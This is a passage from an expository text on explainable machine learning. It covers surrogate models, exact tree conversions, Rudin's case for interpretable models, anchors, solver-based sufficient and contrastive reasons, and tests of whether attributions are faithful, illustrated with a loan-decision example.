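A surrogate can also match a model closely while losing what made the model useful. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its outputs. The paper reports both fidelity and accuracy as R², where 1 is again a perfect match.

| Model | Match with the network | Match with actual costs |
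|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1 | 0.87 |
| Linear model fitted to actual costs | not reported | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate fitted to the network | 0.92 | 0.67 |

The surrogate had high fidelity to the network, but it predicted insurance costs less accurately than a linear model fitted without the network. Even a faithful copy of a good model may therefore not show what drives insurance costs.

The gap is surprisingly large, though. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits for the same population, the difference between 0.78 and 0.67 would mean a linear model could predict about 85% of the network's remaining error. A well-trained network would usually have learned such a simple pattern, so the gap may partly reflect how Eshbaugh trained or tested the models.

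In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 both within that range and for the richest tenth. Its typical error was larger than the network's within the range (0.72 against 0.52) but smaller for the richest tenth (0.84 against 0.93). The fidelity score did not show this reversal because it doesn't use the actual prices.

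The same could happen with the loan rule. If most applicants with a missed payment and low debt defaulted, the rule would be right to decline them where the model approves them, but these disagreements would still lower the rule's fidelity.

### Converting an ensemble of trees exactly

A surrogate for an ensemble of trees can be exact. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) convert a random forest, whose trees vote on the decision, into a single tree that gives the same decision for every possible input. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) quotes an older version of the task, which was to find the tree that best represents a model under a given distribution of inputs. The exact version doesn't need a distribution, so a change in the population can't reduce the tree's fidelity to the forest.

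Each threshold in the forest cuts the range of one feature. Together, the cuts divide the possible inputs into boxes, and the forest's decision is constant inside each box. The loan example has four boxes, one for each kind of applicant. The task is to find the smallest tree that separates boxes with different decisions.

Vidal and colleagues' algorithm does this by solving smaller versions of the same problem. For any block of neighbouring boxes, it searches the possible cuts for the one that leaves the shallowest trees on either side. It stores each answer so that it never solves the same block twice. In the loan example, a cut on missed payments leaves one block where every decision is "approve", which needs no further cuts. The other block needs one more cut, on debt, so the finished tree has three leaves and a depth of two.

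The number of boxes grows very quickly. Ten features with nine thresholds each produce ten billion boxes and about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ blocks. The algorithm can skip most of them, but its running time in the tests still grew exponentially with the number of features. Vidal and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Even checking whether a given tree matches a forest is NP-hard.

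The exact tree can also be far too big to read. Vidal and colleagues used small forests of ten trees, each with at most eight leaves, on six datasets. The table gives the average number of leaves.

| Dataset | Original forest | Exact tree, smallest depth | Exact tree, fewest leaves | Smallest-depth tree after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit data | 47 | 71 | 39 | 16 |
| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 890 | 36 |
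| Average of all six | 51 | 567 | 227 | 33 |

Pruning removes a split if no training case falls on one side of it. Many of these splits concern combinations that don't occur, such as a pregnant man. The pruned tree still agrees with the forest on all the training cases, but it is no longer guaranteed to agree on new ones. Average accuracy on unseen cases barely changed, from 80.4% to 80.3%. However, two models can be equally accurate while making different mistakes, so these figures don't show how often the pruned tree disagrees with the forest.

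Finding the tree with the fewest leaves took about 23 minutes for the breast cancer data and under a second for the FICO data. A faster version guarantees an exact match but not the smallest tree. It took about 0.3 seconds on average and produced trees with about 20% more leaves than the minimum.

A lender's boosted ensemble may have hundreds of trees, many of them deep. An exact tree for such a model would probably be unreadable even if someone could compute it. For a voting forest, the exact tree reproduces only the final decision, so it wouldn't show whether a declined applicant's risk was 0.51 or 0.80. Vidal and Ferry describe a compromise that requires an exact match only for plausible inputs. The lender then has to define "plausible", and the guarantee doesn't cover any applicant outside that definition.

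### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

If an exact tree is small enough to read, the bank can use it to make decisions and retire the ensemble. This thought leads to the best-known objection to post hoc explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues roughly as follows:

1. A separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model completely, nobody would need the model.
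2. An explanation that is right 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. Someone who doesn't know which cases are wrong can't trust it in any particular case, and so can't trust the model either.
3. An explanation can match the model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons for them.
4. Models that people can read directly are often just as accurate.

Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should use readable models from the start.

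The first premise holds for surrogates meant to imitate a whole model, but an explanation can be incomplete but still true. The rule "If there is a missed payment and high debt, decline" leaves out most of the loan formula, yet it is correct for every applicant it covers.

The second premise is weaker than it looks, because the bank can run both the model and the surrogate on any applicant. If the missed-payment rule gives "decline" and the model gives "approve", the bank knows the rule has failed and can discard it for that case. An applicant without access to the model can't make this check.

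The third premise is harder to answer. The missed-payment rule leaves out the debt but agrees with the model on every applicant the bank declines, so comparing the outputs would reveal no error in these cases. The 10% disagreement is therefore not the main problem for declined applicants.

Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect in that model, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, and COMPAS appears to be non-linear, so a linear surrogate could give weight to race because it fits COMPAS poorly. Outsiders could not check the formula because the company keeps it secret. Rudin suggests calling such surrogates "summaries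 of predictions" instead of explanations.

Having two models also makes debugging harder, because when a decision looks wrong, an engineer has to find out whether the fault lies in the model, the surrogate or both.

Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if a readable model performs equally well. A milder proposal would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the stricter proposal but would require the deployer to prove that no readable model of similar accuracy exists. Such a proof is feasible for a narrow class of models, such as trees with at most ten leaves, where algorithms can sometimes find the best possible tree, but hardly for every kind of model a person might be able to read.

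### Are readable models as accurate?

The argument depends heavily on the fourth premise, and the answer varies with the type of data.

For tables, Rudin has good examples. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. An algorithm called CORELS searched for the best short rule list on data from Broward County, Florida, and produced this:

- IF the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest within two years.
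- ELSE IF the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- ELSE IF the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- ELSE predict no arrest.

Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. The result is a strong argument against buying COMPAS, but it is a weaker test of the general claim, because COMPAS was designed by hand by experts and is not a machine-learning model. Rudin also cites studies in which readable and standard machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

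In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models performed just as well as black boxes on the data, and one of them won a prize. Vidal and colleagues found a similar result on the FICO data, where their forests and their pruned trees with about 16 leaves both had an accuracy of 69.7%. However, each forest had only ten shallow trees, so this doesn't show that a 16-leaf tree would be as accurate as the best boosted ensemble.

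Complex models do better in other comparisons. In Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease data, the network was 13.5 percentage points more accurate than the C4.5 tree. Eshbaugh's network explained 87% of the variation in insurance costs, against 78% for a linear model. Neither comparison used the best readable model available. C4.5 chooses its splits one at a time, and Vidal and Ferry report that algorithms which optimise the whole tree can add a few percentage points of accuracy. They still conclude in 2026 that single trees are "rarely competitive" on complex prediction tasks, where ensembles perform better.

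Published comparisons may exaggerate the advantage of complex models. Rudin points out that journals and conferences often reject papers that report little or no improvement, which encourages authors to tune their own method carefully and competing methods poorly. A bank therefore needs to compare the models on its own data. Even a small difference can matter, since one percentage point of accuracy is 10,000 decisions in a million.

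Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect accurate readable models. Many different models often fit a finite dataset almost equally well. The larger and more varied this group, called the Rashomon set, the more likely it is to include a simple model, though this isn't guaranteed for any given dataset. Vidal and Ferry describe algorithms that list all the near-best small trees, so that a bank could choose one that its staff understand. These lists can become unmanageably long, and a tree that is near-best among small trees may still be much less accurate than an ensemble.

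For images, Rudin accepts that deep networks have a large advantage over older methods, and that a short list of pixels would explain nothing. Rudin instead proposes a network that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the bird's head, throat and feathers resemble those of known sparrows. These comparisons are part of the calculation, not a post hoc account of it. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks researchers built them from. But a reader can see only which parts the network matched, because the measure of similarity comes from a deep network that is no easier to interpret than before.

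For text, whether a readable model is a realistic alternative to a black box depends on the task. A linear model that gives each word a weight is readable and can sort messages by topic, so a company can test it against a larger model. No short rule list can summarise a document or answer open-ended questions, so Rudin's choice between a readable model and an equally good black box isn't available for those tasks, at least with present methods.

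### Costs and compromises

A readable model often takes more work to build. Rudin acknowledges that the optimisation problems are hard, analysts need to know the subject, and many organisations lack people with the right training, but argues that the effort is worth making to avoid a bad decision about someone's liberty or health. Reading the model can also help analysts improve the data. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, Rudin and colleagues found that algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. They gained much more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and fitting the models again.

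Readable models also have faults. A small change in the training data can produce a completely different tree. Rudin sees this as an advantage, because experts can pick the version that makes most sense to them. An applicant might not, if the bank's stated reasons changed after every retraining. A readable model also shows only how the bank makes its prediction. Rudin notes that a feature's importance in such a model doesn't show that it causes the outcome.

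A bank can also use a hybrid system of the kind Vidal and Ferry describe, in which a rule list decides the cases it covers and a complex model decides the rest. In the loan example, the rule "no missed payment: approve" would decide half of all applications exactly as the original model does. But the complex model would still decide the other half, which includes everyone the bank declines, and they are the people most likely to ask for reasons.

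Another option is a readable model that is long as a whole but gives a short reason for each refusal. Rudin describes a lender that refuses a loan if any one of many combinations of conditions applies, such as a recent delinquency together with a high percentage of delinquent accounts. The full list might contain hundreds of combinations, but one that fits the applicant is enough to justify the refusal, and it is a rule the lender actually used. An applicant who meets two combinations would still be refused after fixing only one, so the lender should disclose both.

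## Rules for a single decision: anchors and sufficient reasons

When a boosted ensemble refuses a loan applicant, software can search for a rule that fits that decision, even though the ensemble itself contains no list of refusal rules. The rule only has to hold for cases that meet its conditions, so it can be much shorter than a surrogate for the whole model. An anchor is a rule that holds for nearly all of those cases, as estimated from a sample. A sufficient reason holds for all of them, and a solver can prove that it does.

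### How the anchor search works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed the method in *Anchors* (2018), two years after LIME, because they thought readers couldn't tell which other cases a linear explanation applies to. In one example, LIME gave the word "not" a positive weight in a sentence containing "not bad". A reader might wrongly expect "not" to count as praise elsewhere. The anchor for the same sentence was "IF the text contains 'not' and 'bad' THEN predict positive", which applies only to texts containing both words.

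Two numbers describe such a rule. Its precision is the share of cases meeting the rule that get the same decision as the case being explained, and its coverage is the share of all cases that meet the rule. A rule *A* that fits the case *x* is an anchor if

P( f(z) = f(x) | z meets A ) ≥ τ

where *z* is a randomly generated case and τ is usually 0.95. Nobody can compute this probability exactly for an arbitrary model, so the software estimates it. The search starts from an empty rule, which covers everyone, and repeats these steps:

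1. Extend each rule kept from the last round by one more of the applicant's own feature values.
2. Generate random cases that meet each extended rule, and count how often the model gives the same decision.
3. Keep the ten rules with the highest estimated precision.
4. If the sample shows with 95% confidence that a rule's precision is above τ, record it as an anchor. If there are several, prefer the one with the widest coverage.

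To run the model fewer times, the software samples most where the ranking of rules is in doubt. It repeatedly draws new cases for the current best rule and for the rival that could still turn out to be better, and stops when the possible difference between the two is small. Adding a condition can never widen a rule's coverage, so the search also drops any rule that covers less than the best anchor found so far. For text, estimating coverage takes a lot of computation, and according to *A Sea of Words* (2022) the default software looks for the shortest anchor instead.

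If a rule's true precision were 0.95, 59 random cases would all get the same decision less than 5% of the time, so 59 matching decisions are fair evidence that the precision is higher. The rule may still fail for up to one case in twenty, and the applicant has no way to know which cases.

Each of Ribeiro and colleagues' example explanations took from a few seconds to a few minutes. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) reports that one explanation can take several hours in some settings. Its method stores short, general rules from earlier cases and adapts them to new ones, which sped up explanations of the language model Llama 3 (8B) by a factor of 8.74.

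### Precision depends on how the cases are generated

For the declined applicant in the loan example, the possible rules are as follows.

| Rule for "decline" | Precision among real applicants | Precision if the other feature is drawn independently | Coverage among real applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| High debt | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Missed payment and high debt | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |

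At a threshold of 0.95, the anchor contains both conditions however the software draws the cases. At 0.75, "missed payment" alone would qualify as an anchor among real applicants, but not with independent draws.

For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues describe taking a whole row from a dataset and setting the rule's features to the required values. This keeps the correlations among the other features but not their correlations with the fixed ones, so the rule "missed payment" gets a precision of 0.5.

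The choice of how to generate cases resembles the choice between conditional and marginal SHAP. The third bank ignores debt and declines everyone who has missed a payment. Among its real applicants, "high debt" has a precision of 0.8 for refusal, because most people with high debt have also missed a payment. With independent draws, the precision is 0.5, the same as for an empty rule. Only the independent draws show that debt plays no part in the decision. A bank that quotes a precision should state how it generated the cases.

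Ribeiro and colleagues explained a boosted ensemble that predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested. One anchor for "rearrested" was male, black, one to five prior offences, not married, and a crime not against property. They concluded that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail. Their sampling breaks the correlations between race and the other features, so if the model ignored race, adding a condition on race could raise the precision only through sampling noise. The anchor is therefore reasonable evidence that the model used race.

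### The original user study

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students saw some of a model's predictions and then an explanation. They then predicted the model's output for new cases or answered "I don't know". These are the results after one explanation.

| Task | Correct, no explanation | Correct, LIME | Correct, anchor | Share answered, LIME | Share answered, anchor |
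|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 55% | 68% | 100% | 89% | 43% |
| Rearrest | 83% | 98% | 98% | 55% | 25% |
| Questions about image 1 | 62% | 58% | 93% | 72% | 32% |
| Questions about image 2 | 68% | 76% | 99% | 54% | 27% |

Students with anchors answered fewer questions but were usually right when they answered. They were faster, taking 13 seconds per prediction on the income data, compared with 28.5 with LIME. They were not always more accurate than LIME users, though. After a second explanation on the income data, they were right 87% of the time, compared with 90% for LIME users.

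A single anchor usually covers few cases. Across three datasets and three kinds of model, average coverage on test data ranged from 1.1% to 28.6%. Anchors can also become very long near a decision boundary. For one person with a predicted 57% chance of a high salary, the anchor used nine of that person's twelve features. A reader learns little from such a rule except that the case was close. Two anchors with opposite decisions can apply to the same new case, although this is unlikely when both have high precision.

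### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

A sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation, is a set of feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, whereas an anchor leads to the same decision only nearly always. Removing any one value from a sufficient reason would break the guarantee. The corrected SHAP scores rely on sufficient reasons.

A contrastive reason is a smallest set of features that could reverse the decision if they changed while the others stayed the same. The loan model gives these reasons:

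| Applicant | Decision | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both problems | decline | missed payment and high debt together | payment record; debt |
| Neither problem | approve | no missed payment; low debt | payment record and debt together |
| Missed payment only | approve | low debt | debt |
| High debt only | approve | no missed payment | payment record |

The declined applicant has just one sufficient reason. The applicant with neither problem has two, and each fully justifies the approval, so there is no single reason for it.

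A sufficient reason must share at least one feature with every contrastive reason. Otherwise, someone could reverse the decision by changing only the features in a contrastive reason, leaving the supposedly sufficient values untouched. Létoffé and colleagues show that the sufficient reasons are the minimal sets of features that overlap with every contrastive reason, and vice versa. Anyone who has a full list of one kind can therefore work out the other.

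A contrastive reason identifies features but not the values they would need to change the decision. If income is a contrastive reason, the applicant still doesn't know what income would be enough.

### How a solver finds a reason

To check a guarantee, the software writes the model as a set of mathematical constraints, then adds the constraints that the chosen features keep the applicant's values and that the decision is different. It then runs a solver, a program that searches for an input satisfying all the constraints. The guarantee fails if the solver finds one and holds if the solver proves that none exists.

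To find a minimal reason, the software starts with all the features fixed and tries to free them one by one. For the loan applicant with neither problem, it goes like this:

1. Free the payment record and keep debt low. The risk can only be 0.1 or 0.3, so the solver finds no refusal and the payment record stays free.
2. Free debt as well. An applicant with both problems has a risk of 0.8, so the solver finds a refusal and the software fixes debt again.

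The result is "low debt", but it would have been "no missed payment" if the software had tried debt first. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) notes that one input can have several explanations of this kind, and a program that stops at the first one reports whichever explanation its order of features leads to.

The example also shows why the software can't test each feature separately and then free all those that pass. Either feature can be free on its own, but not both. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason earlier methods had to process features in sequence, which is slow for images.

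For neural networks, a quicker check calculates the range of values each unit can take instead of searching for an exact counterexample. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) use a small network that scores the input (0, 1, 1) at 15 for class 1 and 46 for class 2. They fix the second and third features at 1 and let the first vary between 0 and 1. Adding up the smallest and largest possible contributions, layer by layer, gives a range of 15 to 22 for class 1 and 46 to 55 for class 2. The ranges don't overlap, so the two fixed features are sufficient for class 2. When the ranges overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the calculation can overestimate their width.

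### Which models allow fast, exact answers

The time needed to find a reason depends on the type of model and the kind of reason requested. For a single decision tree, finding a minimal sufficient reason takes polynomial time, but finding one with the fewest features is NP-hard, according to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026). The latter task is harder still for neural networks. Finding a contrastive reason with the fewest features takes polynomial time for trees and is NP-hard for neural networks.

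A model that is easy to read may still be hard to explain exactly. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) finds that rule lists look simpler than decision trees but are much harder to analyse. For models that decide by comparing an applicant with the most similar past cases, *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) finds fast algorithms for some settings. In others, explaining a decision becomes intractable once the model uses three or more neighbours.

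*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) proves that, for boosted trees and random forests, computing a minimal sufficient reason takes polynomial time when the number of trees is fixed. But the exponent can grow with the number of trees, so the result gives little assurance that the computation is practical for a lender whose model has several hundred.

These results concern the worst case. Vidal and Ferry point out that NP-hard problems are often solvable in practice, and that better algorithms and hardware have made one major type of solver between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*, a 2024 comparison, tested both kinds of rule on tree models. Every anchor exceeded its 0.95 precision threshold, and sufficient reasons from the program PyXAI almost always had a measured precision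 of 1.

A user might accept a reason that holds with 95% probability in exchange for a shorter rule, but such a rule is not necessarily easier to find. *Unifying Formal Explanations* reports that finding a minimal reason of this kind is NP-hard even for a single decision tree. One difficulty is that adding a true condition can lower a rule's precision. For the loan applicant with high debt only, an empty rule for "approve" has a precision of 0.6 among real applicants. Adding "high debt" lowers it to 0.2, and then adding "no missed payment" raises it to 1. The search can therefore no longer rule out a set of features by testing it with one feature removed.

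### How far solvers had scaled to neural networks by 2026

A ReLU, a common type of network unit, outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. The solver may have to consider both possibilities for every unit. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) reduce this work in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* by first running the network on the case being explained and noting which units are on. The solver then tries those settings first or fixes some of them. Any fixed setting becomes an extra condition of the explanation, so the guarantee remains valid.

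The tests used networks with up to 14 hidden layers of 50 units on images, and up to eight layers on two medical tables, with limits of 5 to 15 minutes per explanation. An earlier method that gave the solver the whole network without such hints never finished on networks with more than four layers. The new method still timed out on some of the deeper image networks, and more often with 200 units per layer. With 13 and 15 features, the medical tables are closer to a typical loan application than the images are.

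The explanations are harder to use than a short rule because they are formulas that can relate features to each other, such as by limiting the sum of two measurements, and can take up megabytes. Kolárik and colleagues use other software to turn them into pictures that show, for example, how far each pixel of a digit could darken without changing the classification.

Boumazouza and colleagues keep the simpler form of explanation, a set of fixed pixels, and use the range calculation to free many pixels at once. For a small convolutional network that reads handwritten digits, their full method took 34 seconds per image and fixed about 114 of the 784 pixels, compared with 57 seconds and 160 pixels for the previous best tool. They also produced the first formal explanations for a small residual network, a deeper design with shortcut connections between layers. Exact tools ran out of time or memory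 on this network. The main search took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre GPU, and the explanations still contained more than half of the pixels on average.

### Which inputs the guarantee covers

Boumazouza and colleagues' guarantees cover only images close to the original. In the digit tests, each pixel outside the explanation could change by at most 5% of its range. A larger change to one of these pixels may therefore still affect the prediction.

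A guarantee over all inputs has the opposite problem, because it includes combinations that cannot occur. Suppose the bank recorded high debt for anyone who missed a payment, so that no applicant could have a missed payment and low debt. A missed payment would then be enough for refusal among possible applicants. A solver without this constraint would still treat the impossible applicant as a counterexample, so the explanation would have to include both conditions.

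Adding the restriction as a constraint gives the shorter rule, but the constraint has to be true. If the bank later changed how it recorded debt, the rule would fail for applicants with only a missed payment. The shorter rule also doesn't show that the model's formula uses debt.

The guarantee can also be checked against only a sample of cases, as Létoffé and colleagues do for complex models, but the sample can miss counterexamples. A random sample of ten loan applicants has a 35% chance of including nobody with only a missed payment, and "missed payment" would then wrongly appear sufficient for refusal. A larger sample would make this error unlikely, but if a combination occurs in one applicant in 1,000, even a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of missing it.

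### Asking questions under constraints

REASONX, the program for querying decision trees mentioned earlier, lets users set such constraints themselves. State and colleagues turn each path through a tree into a set of linear inequalities. The user adds more, such as "age cannot fall" or "the missed payment stays on record", and the program finds which paths remain possible. It can also look for the smallest change that leads to a different decision. Its answers are also inequalities, so the user can build the next question on them.

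The user doesn't have to specify every feature. State and colleagues give the example of a decision tree that predicts whether water in a cup is liquid from the room temperature and the warmth a heater adds. If the room is at −10°C and the heater setting is unknown, REASONX shows that the water is liquid when the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees. Before applying, an applicant with a missed payment could similarly ask what level of debt the bank would accept.

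REASONX's basic explanation is the applicant's path through the tree, which may contain conditions that a sufficient reason leaves out. Suppose the loan tree tests debt first. For an applicant with high debt and no missed payment, the path reads "if debt is high and no payment was missed, approve", but "no missed payment" alone is sufficient for approval. A reader of the path might think that high debt had helped.

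### Choosing among several valid reasons

When a decision has several sufficient reasons, whoever chooses which one to report decides what the applicant learns. The lender in Rudin's example could give a true reason for a refusal but leave out a second one that would still block the loan. A contrastive reason avoids this problem because it includes at least one feature from every sufficient reason.

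A bank could also report the least embarrassing reason for a refusal. If being under 25 and having a low income were each enough for refusal, it could give low income as the reason to every young applicant with a low income. Changing only the age in such an application would not expose this, because low income would still lead to a refusal. An auditor would have to check whether age appears in any sufficient reason, which may require searching many of them. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* lists efficiently counting the minimal explanations for a decision as an open problem.

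Boumazouza and colleagues treat a smaller sufficient explanation as strictly better. This is sensible for comparing programs, but the shortest reason isn't always the most useful to an applicant. If the only condition is a payment missed last year, the applicant has nothing to act on, while a longer reason might include a debt they could pay off.

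## Testing whether explanations reflect the model and reveal its faults

Explanations are hard to test because there is usually no correct one to compare them with. Even in the loan example, the right scores depend on the baseline. Taimeskhanov and Garreau note that researchers have not agreed on what a "correct" explanation would be.

Human judgement is a poor test of whether an explanation reflects the model. Suppose a network labels a photograph "car" because it shows a road. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) points out that comparing the heatmap with a person's outline of the car would penalise a map that correctly highlighted the road. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly, by changing the input, the data or the model and observing the effect.

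| Test | What the tester changes | What the tester measures | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion and insertion | Replaces the features of one input, in order of their scores | How fast the model's output falls or recovers | The top-ranked features affect the output under that kind of replacement |
| Removal and retraining | Removes the top-ranked features from all the data and trains a new model | How much accuracy the new model loses | Those features carried information that the rest of the input lacked |
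| Weight randomisation | Replaces the learned weights with random ones | How much the explanation changes | The explanation depends on the weights |
| Planted fault | Trains a model to rely on a chosen artefact | Whether the explanation points to the artefact | The method can find that fault in that setting |

### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion test removes an image's pixels in order from most to least important and plots the model's probability for its predicted class as they are removed. A steep fall gives a small area under the curve, so a smaller area is better. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

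For the declined loan applicant, deletion can use replacement values from the applicant with neither problem. Removing the missed payment first then lowers the risk from 0.8 to 0.2 and then to 0.1, while removing the debt first lowers it from 0.8 to 0.3 and then to 0.1. Deletion therefore gives a better result to any attribution that ranks the missed payment higher. Scores of 0.40 and 0.30 get the same result as scores of 0.60 and 0.50, because deletion uses only their order.

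Sarpong and Commey list two other tests of faithfulness: "comprehensiveness", how far the output falls when the top features are removed, and "sufficiency", how far it falls when only those features remain.

A feature ranking should at least beat a random order. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) reports that ranking by SHAP scores did so in a forecasting model. The average gap between the SHAP and random orders was 0.22 for deletion and 0.27 for insertion, and both gaps remained statistically significant in repeated runs with different random background samples. The insertion gap varied more across sales series. These results are evidence that the scores contain information about the model, but a fairly crude ranking could also beat a random one.

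The main objection to this test is that the altered inputs are unlike anything in the training data, as Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledged. If the test adds an oval patch of pixels to a plain background, the network may detect a balloon. A fall in the output may mean that the alteration removed important evidence, or just that the picture no longer resembles the training data.

The choice of replacement values also affects which method scores best. In the loan example, suppose the replacement values come from someone who has a missed payment and low debt. Replacing the missed payment then leaves the input unchanged, so attributions that rank debt first score higher.

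Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found the same sensitivity in image networks. They ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 images, replacing pixels with noise, a single colour, a local average and other values. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on which replacement they used.

Picard and colleagues show that the problem exists even for a linear model. If the output is the sum of each feature *x_i* times its weight *w_i*, setting a feature to zero lowers the output by *w_i x_i*, so gradient times input ranks the features best. Adding random noise to a feature changes the output by *w_i* times the noise, so the best ranking depends only on the weights, and the plain gradient provides it. Both methods describe the linear model correctly. This agrees with Han and colleagues' finding that methods do better on a test when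 they alter features in the same way as the test does.

Insertion gave more stable rankings, but this was because about 80% of its score built up while the images were still far from natural. The test may therefore mostly favor whichever method restores a familiar kind of image soonest. No standard replacement both removed the information and kept the image natural, and networks often predicted a class confidently from an image containing only replacement values. Picard and colleagues propose generating a separate replacement image for each network, which improves the trade-off without eliminating it.

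On tabular data, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that none of eight Shapley variants did best on every measure. The zero baseline had the best deletion score. Variants that concentrated their attributions on a few features tended to do better on insertion, but their attributions also changed more when the input changed slightly. None of these measures reliably predicted how clear people found the explanations.

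### Methods designed to do well on the tests

If people define a faithful explanation as one with a small deletion area or a large insertion area, software can optimise for that directly. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a second network to rank an image's pixels. At each training step, the software keeps only the top *k* pixels, for a random *k*, and measures how closely the original model's output on this masked image matches its output on the full image. The second network learns rankings that preserve the output for any *k*. It can then explain a new image in one pass.

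The method beat its competitors on average in faithfulness, robustness and speed. Its high insertion and deletion scores are weak evidence, though, because it learned to produce them. Its maps also passed the weight randomisation test and stayed stable under small changes to the image, which is stronger evidence.

A single ranking may also not do well for every *k*. Møller and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the best set of *k* features is always part of the best set of *k* + 1, but interactions between features can violate this. If one feature is the most useful alone, but two others are the most useful pair, no ranking gives both the best single feature and the best pair.

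Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, found a less obvious case of optimising for the test. Several recent versions of integrated gradients use an image generator to choose the baseline and a curved path from it to the input. One of them, DiffIG, chose its paths with the help of a reward trained on the insertion and deletion score later used to evaluate it.

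Kavak and Wachinger tested the path and the baseline separately, using three datasets and two types of classifier. When they straightened the generators' paths but kept the end points, the attributions scored as well as before or better. When they shuffled the generated baselines among the images, deletion scores improved in every setting. The best method overall used no generator and averaged ordinary integrated gradients over baselines of random noise. It ranked first among 15 methods on seven of nine measures and second on the other two.

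These results are a good reason to try several simple baselines before building an elaborate path. But Kavak and Wachinger proposed the winning method, and some of the nine measures were deletion and insertion scores, which depend on the values used to replace features.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs by retraining. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), replaces the highest-scoring pixels of every training and test image with the average colour and trains a new network on the altered images. Because the new network has seen these replacements during training, any loss of accuracy should come from the missing information.

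A ResNet-50 network classified 76.68% of normal ImageNet photographs correctly. With a random 90% of the pixels removed, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but networks retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop without retraining therefore came from the images being unlike those the network was trained on, not from the loss of information.

Hooker and colleagues tested 18 versions of attribution methods on three image collections, training five networks for each level of removal. Removing the pixels chosen by the gradient, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient) lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels did. Removing those chosen by SmoothGrad-squared or VarGrad lowered it far more than random removal did. SmoothGrad-squared averages the squares of gradients computed on noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes the variance of those gradients.

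But the new network is a different model and can learn to use features that the original ignored. In the loan example, suppose we blank everyone's payment record and train a new model to reproduce the bank's decisions. It can use debt instead and still match the bank's decision for 90% of applicants, because missed payments and high debt usually occur together. Yet clearing the missed payment would reverse every refusal by the original model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until the test has removed all the features that carry the same information, so they recommend testing several levels of removal.

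Song, Cha and Seo found a more serious problem in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, latest version 2026). They compared removing scattered pixels from bird photographs with removing a single rectangle. Neither method used any information from the model.

| Share of pixels removed | Accuracy after retraining, scattered pixels | Accuracy after retraining, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
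| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neither pattern contains any information about what the original network used, yet the rectangle gets a far better score because a large rectangle can remove the whole bird. Scattered removal leaves pixels from every part of the bird, and these are usually similar to the neighbouring pixels that were removed.

ROAR therefore rewards blurry maps, which mark pixels in solid areas. Blurring an attribution map cannot add information about the model, yet when Song and colleagues blurred existing maps, ROAR scores improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. Scores on ROAD, a later test intended to correct some of ROAR's faults, improved in 78 of 81. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, so the shape of the removed areas may partly explain why these two methods did well. It may also partly explain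 why the gradient and integrated gradients, whose maps are more scattered, did poorly.

### Scrambling the model's weights

An explanation of what a network has learned should change when the network's learned weights are replaced with random values. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomized a trained network's weights layer by layer, working back from the output layer until all the weights were random, and compared the saliency maps before and after using several similarity measures.

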